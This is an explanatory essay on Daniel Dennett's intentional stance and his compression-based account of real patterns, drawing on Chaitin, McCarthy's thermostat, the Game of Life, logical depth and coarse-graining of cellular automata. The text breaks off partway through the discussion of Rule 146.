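# The intentional stance and real patterns: when beliefs and goals are the cheapest way to predict a complex system

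## What does it mean to predict a system by its beliefs and goals?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do. The predictor assumes that the thing has certain beliefs and goals, assumes that it is rational, and expects whatever act would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. People do this with one another all day, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave the practice its name and built a theory of mind on it. He held that it is a method of prediction like any other, that it works on a good many things besides people, and that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense of the word. ("Intentional" here is a philosopher's term, which Dennett took from Franz Brentano. It refers to the way a belief or a wish is *about* something, and has little to do with acting on purpose.)

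Dennett set out the idea in the article *Intentional Systems* (1971) and defended it in an Oxford lecture, *True Believers* (1981). He reprinted the lecture in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which made the phrase standard. His article *Real Patterns* (1991) added the argument that the patterns found this way are real because they compress the data.

### One chess computer, three stances

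The example in the 1971 article is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move.

Someone who knew the physical state of every component in a chess computer and the laws of nature could predict its next move. They would trace the energy of the opponent's last input through the circuits until the computer printed its reply. Dennett calls this the physical stance. He grants that it would work in principle, but there would be too many variables for any person or machine to calculate the result.

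In the design stance, we predict the machine from what its parts are for and ignore what it is made of. A person who has the program can work through its instructions by hand to find the move the machine ought to print. The parts can be described at different levels of detail, as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At every level, the predictor assumes that each part does its job. Most people predict alarm clocks this way, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside.

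Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the machine to make it. To do this, the opponent needs a list of the machine's goals and their relative weights (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints that the rules impose, and an estimate of what information the machine has. That information may well include facts about the opponent, such as a weakness for exchanges of knights and bishops, which may change the machine's best move.

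The intentional stance seldom predicts a single chess move. Dennett observes that most positions allow very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, he later wrote that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which is a chess player's rough guess, not a measurement. Even so, the opponent is left with a short list of moves to prepare for.

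The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance doesn't depend on the word "belief", and whether beliefs exist is a separate dispute. Dennett accepted that readers uneasy with the word could say "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" instead, since the calculation and its result stay the same.

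### The recipe

The 1981 lecture gives the procedure in four steps. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want on the same grounds, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett interprets the "ought" in the recipe by starting from ideal rationality: an agent with no contradictory beliefs, who draws every conclusion that bears on its current situation. The predictor lowers this estimate of the agent's rationality as predictions fail. Without some assumption of rationality, ascribing beliefs and goals to an agent yields no predictions. For example, if we don't assume a mouse is rational, it could believe there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right, want to eat and stay alive, and still do anything, however stupid.

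The working rule for beliefs is to assume that an agent believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. A man who watched someone load a gun knows that it is loaded, and few will believe him if he denies knowing. He probably doesn't know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, though he could easily count, because it doesn't interest him. False beliefs need a special explanation, and Dennett points out that this explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

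The predictor starts by attributing basic desires to the agent: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means of getting these things. Self-destructive, bizarre or very specific desires need a special explanation. For very specific desires, the explanation is usually that the agent has language. It is hard to see what could justify attributing a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy to a creature without language.

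The predictor has to work out beliefs and desires together, because an agent's beliefs depend on which truths are relevant to its interests, and the means it wants depend on its beliefs. Dennett admits that this is circular, but he constrains the attributions with the creature's demonstrable needs, the regularities in its behavior, and the expectation that natural selection has designed it reasonably well. The predictor can then conclude that the mouse will go right without first testing it in a maze.

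When a prediction fails, people tend to suppose first that the agent lacked some information or that they misjudged its goals, and only then doubt that it is rational. With enough of these revisions, any behaviour can be made to fit. Dennett raises this objection to his own view, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose that the lectern is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world, and desires above all to remain there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replies that nobody learned anything from this, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance gets credit only for predictions that the predictor did not have beforehand. This test excludes the lectern, but it gives no measure for cases in between.

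### When the machine breaks

Every stance above the physical one rests on an assumption that may be false. The design stance assumes that the system works. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so that the system will act sensibly. When an assumption fails, the predictor has to use a stance that doesn't depend on it. Dennett's example is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. Knowing what the clock is for no longer helps, and predicting what it will do requires physics. A milder case is a chess program with a bug that makes it abandon its queen. An opponent who expects good moves will be surprised, but a programmer who has read the code can predict the mistake without using physics.

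Breakdowns are also when the physical stance is easy to use, because the cause is often a single fact that anyone can find, such as a plug lying on the floor or flood water in the cabinet.

*Real Patterns* gives the general rule in its last footnote. Physical-stance predictions trump design-stance predictions, which trump intentional-stance predictions, but the lower stances lose "portability" and usually require an unmanageable amount of computation. If two stances yield conflicting predictions of the same event, the lower one wins because it assumes less. In chess, the expectation that a player will not give away a queen is portable because it applies to any competent opponent, human or machine, whereas a trace of the circuits holds for one machine in one state. A lower-stance prediction can trump only if somebody finishes it, so a club player's guess about a chess computer's next move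 is more useful than a half-finished physical calculation.

### McCarthy's thermostat

If predictive success is the test, many odd things pass it to some degree. Dennett mentions clams and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. He also mentions lightning, which an electrician said always wants the best way to ground when explaining how to protect a water pump. The most notorious case is the thermostat, which John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", analyzed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

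McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. When the philosopher John Searle asked him what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed the same three beliefs. Searle called this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

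McCarthy concedes that no one needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and says he insists on ascribing them partly as a provocation. But a thermostat is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing beliefs involves. Each belief corresponds to a state of the mechanism, arises from observation, and leads to action that serves the goal. The ascription is also slightly useful in practice, because the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature in different ways.

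McCarthy also describes a time when the upstairs of his house was too hot. The question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck. Asking about false beliefs gave the household two sensible places to look, but the answer came from taking the physical stance. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat with its wires cut knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps whoever has to repair it. So one can use a lower stance for only part of a system, describing the sensor by what it "knows" and the wire as cut.

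McCarthy was mainly interested in larger machines. He argues that there is reason to ascribe beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing, because we usually can't see its state at a given moment, a simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and beliefs may support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. His *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) describe a plan to make the thermostat more elaborate until it becomes hard to say what we know about it without using mental terms.

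Dennett had already done something similar with a simple thermostat, first taking content away from its beliefs and then adding it. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and with other attachments the same device would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it can believe only that some A is too F or too G. He then adds an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer cold from the news that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to shop around for boiler fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job and so narrows what its states could be about, until in practice only one interpretation fits. He finds no "magic moment" in this process at which real representation begins. This is why both men accept that the thermostat has beliefs. If it differs from a person only in degree, denying it beliefs means drawing a line somewhere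 above it, and they see no place to draw one. Dennett adds that the difference in degree is enormous, and that understanding the inside of a thermostat tells one very little about the inside of a human being.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher mostly on Dennett's side, proposes a "unity condition" for deciding which systems count as having beliefs and goals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food" groups together facts that physiology would explain separately. A thermostat has one switch and one mechanism behind it, which already explains all the cases that a belief would group together. This seems right about any particular thermostat, but less clearly right about thermostats as a class, because the same three beliefs apply to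 thermostats with different mechanisms.

### The Martian physicists

An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick turned this into an objection, which Dennett retells. He imagines Martians who find human beings as simple as engineers find thermostats. They see Wall Street as a swarm of particles, and they are such good physicists that they can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will spell out the closing Dow Jones average. They never use the intentional stance or even the design stance. It would seem to follow that people are believers only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics.

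Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict the motion of his fingers on the dial and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have moved his fingers in indefinitely many other ways, or someone else could have made the call, with the same effect on the market. All of these are ways of ordering 500 shares. A Martian who misses this is like a person who has studied one spark plug down to its atoms without realizing that a different sort would fit the same socket and run the engine as well.

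He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who both hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call in her kitchen. Her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a great many things, including the braking at an intersection five miles away that prevents a collision. The Earthling's prediction looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could tell from some noises in a kitchen that the man who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

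A member of the Oxford audience objected that a Martian who included the Earthling in his physics would have foreseen the Earthling's prediction and so would not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed but thought the puzzle remained. The Martian would see the prediction emerge letter by letter from his own calculations, but he would still have no idea how a lump of matter so cut off from the relevant events could produce a true sentence about them. Dennett also notes that his story is flawed, because a Martian who bets with an Earthling is already treating him as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He thinks this flaw is hard to avoid, since beings who observe, predict and communicate must at least see themselves as having beliefs and wishes.

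The Martians could reply by rerunning their physics with other finger movements and finding that the effect on the market is the same. But they would have to do so case by case, and they could not learn from the physics which movements to try next, or why a slip of one finger that changes the 500 to 5,000 matters when a change of hand does not.

The reply also shifts Dennett's position. In 1971 he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which comes close to conceding Nozick's point. Ten years later he admitted that he had sometimes invited that reading, and he withdrew it. He now held that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is a fact about the world. This argument depends heavily on there being a pattern that exists whether or not anybody looks for it. Dennett called such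 a pattern "real" in 1981, but he gave no general test for telling a real pattern from a fanciful one until 1991, when he used compression as the test.

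## When does a pattern in data count as real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett works out his test on something much simpler than a mind: six small pictures, which he calls frames and labels A to F. Each has 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. One program made all six by starting from the same design, which Dennett calls "bar code", and spoiling some of the dots at random. Each row of bar code repeats ten black dots followed by ten white, which gives five black bars side by side. In frame D, bar code is almost perfect. A and C both have 25 percent noise, with the spoiled dots in different places. F has so much noise that nobody can see any bars in it, so readers have to take Dennett's word that it started as bar code.

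Dennett resists saying that bar code is in F, though anyone who knows how the program works may want to say it is, since the same design went into every frame. He thinks a pattern must be recognisable, at least in principle, and the phrase "indiscernible pattern" sounds to him like a contradiction. So he needs a standard of discernibility that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight, and he takes it from the theory of data compression.

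### Randomness as incompressibility

A sender can describe any frame, patterned or not, to someone who can't see it by sending a bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits. A sender who has noticed the bars can instead send the rule for printing bar code, followed by the exceptions. If the rule and the exceptions together take fewer than 900 bits, the frame has a pattern.

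The idea rests on a definition of randomness that Chaitin (1975), in *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, explained with two series of twenty binary digits:

01010101010101010101

01101100110111100010

Chaitin, a mathematician, got the second series by tossing a coin, but a coin could also have produced the first, which is 01 repeated ten times. Coin tosses are equally likely to produce any of the 2²⁰ series of this length (just over a million), so the origin of a series doesn't determine whether it is random. Chaitin instead defines a series as random if the smallest program that specifies it to a computer has about as many bits as the series itself. "Print 01 ten times" is enough to specify the first series, and the instruction for a million repetitions would be hardly any longer. For the second, there seems to be nothing better than quoting it in full.

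According to Dennett, data have a pattern if and only if some description of them is more efficient than the verbatim bit map. Every such description describes a real pattern, so the same data can contain several.

Patterns in this sense are rare because there are few short programs. Chaitin shows that only about one series in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and each further bit saved at least halves that bound. If a sender can shorten the description of a frame by a hundred bits, coin tosses almost certainly did not produce that frame.

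### What the exceptions cost

Suppose the noise has reversed a share *p* of the dots. The receiver already has the rule for bar code and needs to know which dots break it. The cost depends on how many different sets of exceptions there could have been: the logarithm of that number, to base 2, is the number of bits needed to pick out one set. For 900 dots this comes to about 900 × H(*p*), where H is the binary entropy:

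H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At 10 percent noise, for example, H is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits per dot, for a total of 422 bits for the frame. The table compares the number of bits this method needs with the number needed by a cruder method, which lists the position of every exception as a separate number.

| Share of dots reversed | Number of exceptions | Bits at 900 × H(*p*) | Bits at 10 per exception |
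|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 90 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 2,250 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 | 2,970 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,500 |

At 25 percent, the noise level of frames A and C, the exceptions cost 730 bits. That leaves a saving of 170 bits, out of which the sender still has to pay for the rule. Chaitin has the same case in another form: if three-quarters of the digits in a series are of one kind and a quarter of the other, a program of about four-fifths its length can print it, whatever the order of the digits. At 50 percent the exceptions cost as much as the bit map, and the rule comes on top. This is why Dennett can say that describing F as bar code with exceptions will on average take slightly more bits than the bit map. (Above 50 percent the pattern comes back. A frame with 75 percent of its dots reversed is a negative of bar code with 25 percent noise.)

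The last column matters because it is the obvious way to read Dennett's own example, in which he describes frame D as bar code "with the following exceptions: dots 57, 88", and so on. Identifying one of 900 dots takes ten bits, since nine bits can distinguish only 512. At 10 percent noise, the 90 exceptions therefore take 900 bits, as many as the bit map, so nothing is saved. At 25 percent, the list is two and a half times as long as the bit map. The method is wasteful because it also encodes the order of the exceptions, which makes no difference to the frame. Ninety positions can be listed in 90! different orders, and specifying one of them uses about 459 of the 900 bits.

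So frames A and C contain bar code under one code but not the other. Dennett's definition deals with half of this problem because it requires only that some shorter description exist. If a clumsy code fails to shorten the data, that isn't evidence against a pattern.

The bits needed to state the rule are harder to eliminate. Dennett's phrase "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" takes about 400 bits at eight bits a character. Adding the 730 bits of exceptions in frame A brings the total to about 1,130, well over the 900 bits of the bit map. Dennett does say that the description should be "suitably encoded", and a language built for describing pictures of bars would state the rule in far fewer bits, but somebody has to choose that language.

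Chaitin answers this worry for long series. Translating a program from one computer language into another adds a fixed number of bits, regardless of the length of the series, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow. Dennett can use this answer because he treats each frame as part of an indefinitely larger body of data. At 25 percent noise, the rule saves about 0.19 bits for every further dot, while its own length stays the same. Even a 400-bit rule therefore saves more bits than it takes to state after a little over 2,100 dots, or less than two and a half frames. The choice of language can affect whether a noisy pattern in a single small frame counts as real, but it hardly matters with enough data.

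Ordinary compression software shows the same gradual loss. The blog Geometry Matters describes a demonstration that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse uses, with six checkerboard images of increasing noise. Each image is 65 KB uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

### Why a name is no compression

Sending a frame's letter, such as "F", takes three bits when there are six frames, but it works only if the receiver already has labelled copies of all six. Dennett discusses this shortcut in a footnote. A fair comparison has to use a system that could transmit any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so giving each its own name requires names of up to 900 bits, as long as the bit map.

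The footnote also excludes tailor-made codes from the definition. If a sender could add a new word to the language for every frame, every frame would have a short description and none would be random. Dennett compares this to using proper names in ordinary speech, where "Alf is tall and Bill is tall and..." is the least efficient way to state a generalization.

### Patterns nobody has noticed

On this definition, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett supports this by changing the format of frame B. He cuts its 900 bits into groups of four and writes each group as a hexadecimal (base-16) digit. Each bar is ten bits wide, so the bars don't line up with the groups of four, and a reader would struggle to tell the resulting string from a random one. But it contains the same bits. People see the bars in the printed frame because human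 vision is good at detecting edges and contrasts. Creatures with other senses might see nothing there, and might find patterns in data that look random to us.

Knowledge affects which patterns a person can see as much as eyesight does. Expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. The experts' advantage comes from regularities that were already in the real position, so it largely disappears on the random board.

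The definition also makes it much easier to show that a pattern exists than that none does. A single description shorter than the data is enough to prove there is a pattern, but failing to find one doesn't prove the data are random. Chaitin showed that randomness can be impossible to prove, because a given set of axioms cannot prove the randomness of any series much more complex than the axioms themselves.

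Frame F is an awkward case because the program that made it used a pseudo-random generator, a short routine whose output looks random. Dennett mentions in another footnote that anyone with a description of the routine could reproduce its output exactly. The rule for bar code, the routine and its starting number therefore together describe F completely. If they come to fewer than 900 bits, F has a real pattern after all, and bar code is part of the description. Dennett's verdict that bar code is lost in F holds for descriptions that list the exceptions, and he himself limits it to "this system" of description.

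### When the exact dots don't matter

People often don't need a perfect copy of a picture. If all that matters is that the picture shows bar code with 25 percent noise, then A and C count as the same pattern, though many of their dots differ. For other purposes, people ignore the noise and just say "bar code". Sometimes they remove the noise, as a copy editor removes misprints.

These looser descriptions are very short, but they don't identify a particular frame. "Bar code with 25 percent noise" fits more than 2⁷⁰⁰ different frames. The Bactra Review, discussing Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren*, points out that reproducing one particular run of coin tosses takes as many bits as there were tosses, but anyone who only wants a series with the same statistics can toss a coin. Randomness is easy to compress if only the statistics matter. Frame F also has a short description of this kind,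 "half black, half white, in no order", and it would be odd to conclude that F is full of pattern. The strict test therefore has to count the bits needed to specify the exceptions, even when the person using the pattern has no interest in them.

### Jones and Brown

People who use patterns to predict accept some exceptions, and two people may accept different ones. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones sees bar code with a lot of noise. Brown has found some further regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a much more complicated pattern and expects to be wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is "more real" and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on his pattern, and that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

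Both men can do well by betting on their predictions. Suppose they find people who see only random dots and will bet a dollar at even odds on each one. In 100 bets, Jones gets 67 dots right and 33 wrong, so he makes $34. Brown gets 95 right and five wrong, so he makes $90. But Brown has to work hard for each prediction. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, he makes $102 to Brown's $90.

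Jones shouldn't bet against Brown, though. Every dot is either black or white, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they are never wrong about the same dot, they disagree on 38 dots in a hundred, and Brown is right about 33 of those, or 87 percent. If their mistakes sometimes coincide, Brown is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. He therefore has better information about the colour of the next dot. Dennett's claim that there may be no ground for calling one of them right and the other wrong holds for whether each pattern is there, since both predict better than chance.

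Over 900 dots, listing the exceptions to Jones's rule takes 823 bits, while listing the exceptions to Brown's takes only about 258. Brown's full description is therefore shorter as long as his rule takes less than about 565 bits more to state than Jones's. But by the definition, both patterns are real if both descriptions are under 900 bits, regardless of which is shorter. The choice between them then depends on how dangerous a mistake is, how quickly the pattern can be picked out, and how much effort the predictor can put into calculation.

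Scientists constantly choose between simple patterns and more complicated ones that fit the data more closely. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives the example of sea level. The earth's rotation produces the simplest pattern in the measurements, an ellipsoid in which the sea surface is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, but this pattern leaves large errors. Uneven mass inside the earth produces a more complicated pattern, in which the sea is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents, winds and differences in water density produce still finer patterns, such as a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Oceanographers treat all of these patterns as real.

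In *Computational Mechanics*, the physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield say that, as far as they know, Dennett was the first to make error-tolerant prediction central to an account of what patterns are. He did not discover that simple predictors make more mistakes.

McAllister thinks that tolerating noise undermines the test, because any data can be split into any pattern plus a remainder. A perfect copy of bar code, for example, could be described as solid black with 400 exceptions. Specifying the exceptions would take about 892 bits, which saves fewer bits than are needed to state how many exceptions there are. Compression is supposed to pick out the splits that matter. But the pattern that a real cause produces in a set of measurements may give the shortest description of them only under some conditions. If the other influences on the measurements change while that cause stays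 the same, a spurious pattern can compress the new data better, and the test no longer picks out the pattern that the cause produces.

Frames A and F come close to being such a case, since the same program made both from the same design and only the noise increased. Dennett accepts the result there because he is asking which patterns are in the data. McAllister wants patterns to be evidence of what produced the data, and a test whose result depends on the noise is a poor guide to that. His objection also assumes that only the best compression counts, whereas Dennett's definition counts a pattern as real as long as it gives a description shorter than the bit map, though with enough noise a pattern fails by either standard.

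Dennett thinks evolution and culture made much of the choice between simple and accurate patterns long before anybody thought about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most purposes, and economists treat people in markets as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, an assumption that is useful even though it is false often enough to matter. In all these cases the simpler pattern also takes less work to apply. Description length measures the bits needed to state a pattern, but not the steps needed to get a prediction from it.

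## How much work does the intentional stance save?

Dennett's main example of how the intentional stance saves work is a chess player inside the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and advances in steps called generations. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is in the next generation. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

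This rule is the entire physics of the Life world. Anyone who knows which cells are on can use it to work out every later generation exactly, because Life has no hidden variables and no chance. Predictions from the physical stance are therefore always correct in Life, and their only drawback is the amount of calculation they require.

### From cells to chess moves

Some arrangements of cells behave in ways that are easy to remember. A square of four cells never changes. A glider is a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations and regains its shape. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four generations and then return to its own shape.

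Someone who recognises a glider can skip most of the calculation. After 4,000 generations, it will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal. To get the same answer from the rule, they would have to update the 25 cells in and around the glider 4,000 times, for a total of 100,000 updates. The shortcut works only if nothing is in the way, since a stray group of cells can destroy the glider. It also describes a moving object that appears only in the higher-level description, because the cells themselves never move.

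Gliders and eaters can serve as parts of larger machines, including, in principle, a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any program. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's calculation that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. A viewer far enough away to see the whole machine would see only a hazy glow.

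A universal machine can run a chess program, so Dennett imagines one that plays chess against itself. An observer who suspects this can track the machine's symbols and internal states instead of gliders. Each step of the machine involves a huge number of cells over many generations, but the observer can look it up in one line of the machine's table. The prediction fails if debris drifts in and breaks the machine, or if the observer has misread which gliders stand for which symbols. Otherwise it is exact and includes any blunders in the chess program. But the observer still has to follow every step of the program, and there may be many between one chess move and the next.

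The observer can skip these steps too by taking the intentional stance. They read the position on the board, assume that the machine is trying to checkmate its opponent, and look for a good move. They can then translate the move back into the stream of gliders that stands for it. Debris can still make the prediction wrong, and now bad play by the program can too.

Dennett describes the saving as the difference between working out White's best move in one's head and calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. With 10¹³ cells and 10⁵ generations, the physical stance takes 10¹⁸ cell updates, while a person using the intentional stance weighs perhaps half a dozen moves. A computer would need about 32 years to make those updates at a billion a second, or twelve days at a trillion a second.

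These numbers are rough. An efficient simulator would skip any cell whose neighbourhood had not changed since the last generation, because that cell can't change either. On the other hand, the machine can take at most 10⁵ steps in 10⁵ generations, and a decent chess program may well need far more than that to choose a move. The saving would be enormous even if the estimate were off by a factor of a thousand.

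### Fewer bits or fewer steps

Dennett calls this saving "compression", the word he used for the frames of dots, but it is a different kind of saving. In Life, the physical description, which consists of the rule and the starting state, is already about a hundred thousand times shorter than the bit map, and it has no exceptions. A bit map of the whole history would take 10¹⁸ bits, one for each cell in each generation. The starting state takes 10¹³ bits, and the rule takes 18, one for each combination of a cell's state (on or off) and the number of its neighbours that are on (zero to eight).

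Knowing that the machine plays chess hardly shortens this description. The builder's plan might shorten it by listing repeated parts and their positions instead of individual cells. But the plan and the rule together determine every cell, and therefore every chess move, so adding the moves would only make the description longer. The intentional stance chiefly saves computation. Dennett mentions "computational leverage" and the amount of calculation required, but his definition of a real pattern depends only on the number of bits in a description.

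An observer who treats the system as a chess player needs much less information to start. Four bits are enough to record which piece, if any, is on a square, so the whole board takes 256 bits, plus a few for details such as whose turn it is. The physical stance requires all 10¹³ bits of the starting state. But the chess observer needs less information because they predict less. A board position and a list of good moves don't determine the state of any cell until the observer adds the scheme that links moves to gliders, and even with that scheme, most of the plane remains undetermined.

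Outside Life, predictors almost never know the complete starting state. Dennett's example is a man who ducks when someone throws a brick at him. To predict this from physics, one would have to trace the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Nobody has the measurements this requires, and nobody could finish the calculation even with them. In Life, the complete starting state is available, so only the difficulty of the calculation remains.

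### Measures that count time

Chaitin's measure of randomness, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, is usually called Kolmogorov complexity. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that it sets no limit on how long the program may run. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) raises the complaint that a very short program is not very practical if it takes a million years to answer.

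The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts both. The Levin complexity of a string *x* is the smallest value, over all programs *p* that produce *x*, of

length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)

where the length is in bits and the time is in steps. Each doubling of the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program. This is a sensible rate for someone who has to search for the program, since one extra bit doubles the number of programs to try and a doubled time limit doubles the work on each.

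Levin's measure is a poor way to measure the work the intentional stance saves, because it counts only the logarithm of the running time. Calculating the entire Life plane takes 10¹⁸ steps, which adds only about 60 bits. If the builder's plan came to a billion bits, that addition would be negligible. The measure was not designed to show how long someone who already has the program must wait for the result.

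A fixed time limit suits the chess opponent better. Goldberg and colleagues discuss the standard problem of deciding whether a program of at most *s* bits can produce a given string in at most *t* steps. Suppose an opponent has three minutes to prepare for the next move and a computer that makes a billion cell updates a second. The computer can make 1.8 × 10¹¹ updates in that time, less than a five-millionth of what the physical stance requires. The physical description is short and exact, but computing a prediction from it would take too long, so a rough guess from the intentional stance is the best prediction available.

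None of these measures includes the work of finding the higher-level description. Dennett compares someone looking at the chess-playing plane to a cryptographer with a new coded message. There may be an excellent way to read the gliders as chess moves, but finding it could take longer than running the plane. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish recognising that data are compressible from finding the short program, and they note that very general learning problems of this kind are intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography hold. An observer who finds the scheme can use it for every later game, so the work of finding it matters less the longer they watch.

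The physicist Charles Bennett asked how much computation an object shows signs of having required. He calls this amount the object's logical depth in *Complexity in the Universe*. The simplest definition, one of the tentative versions that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes from him, is the running time of the shortest program that outputs the object. But this definition ignores programs that are a few bits longer and might run far faster.

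Bennett therefore considers all the programs that produce the object and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, which is the chance of typing it at random. An object is *t* deep with *b* bits of confidence if the programs that finish within *t* steps have less than 2⁻ᵇ of the total weight. With *b* = 10, fast programs must account for less than a thousandth of the chance of getting the object.

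Both very orderly and very disorderly objects are shallow by this definition. A short program can quickly print a million zeros, and the best a program can do with a million coin tosses is print them out, which is also quick. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because they look random but a small, slow program can compute them, though nobody has proved that there isn't a small, fast one. Depth also need not match age, since an old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate how it aged.

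The state of the Life plane after its last generation may be deep in the same way. Printing it cell by cell takes only about 10¹³ steps, but the program has to contain all the cells. The builder's plan and the rule might be much shorter, but they take 10¹⁸ updates to produce the result. If the plane is deep, no short description will reproduce it quickly. The intentional stance is fast because it doesn't reproduce the plane. The moves of a single chess game are shallow, since eighty moves fit into about 400 bits and a program can just print them. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross later used logical depth in their own account of real patterns.

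### Systems without shortcuts

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to their exact future. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes as much computation as running it for a million steps. A glider on an empty plane is reducible because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so dividing the number of steps by four gives how far it has moved. The Game of Life as a whole is irreducible because some of its patterns work as universal computers. No general method can even decide whether a starting pattern will eventually die out, since this is equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

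Wolfram's evidence came mostly from numerical experiments on simpler systems, the elementary cellular automata. These consist of a row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255. He suggested that most of the rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that this explains why scientists find complex systems in nature so hard to predict.

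In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied that this would be a serious problem only if people needed exact predictions. People usually want coarser ones. A weather forecaster, for instance, does not need the position of every molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore looked for simpler automata that predict the large-scale behaviour of the original ones, a procedure known as coarse-graining.

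Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and gives each block a single colour according to some scheme. It then looks for a new rule that acts on the blocks. For every starting row, running the original automaton for *N* steps and then colouring the blocks must give the same result as colouring the blocks first and then running the new rule for one step. One coarse update then replaces *N* steps of *N* cells, which reduces the number of updates by a factor of *N*².

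The behaviour of Rule 146, for example, looks random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three of its cells were black.

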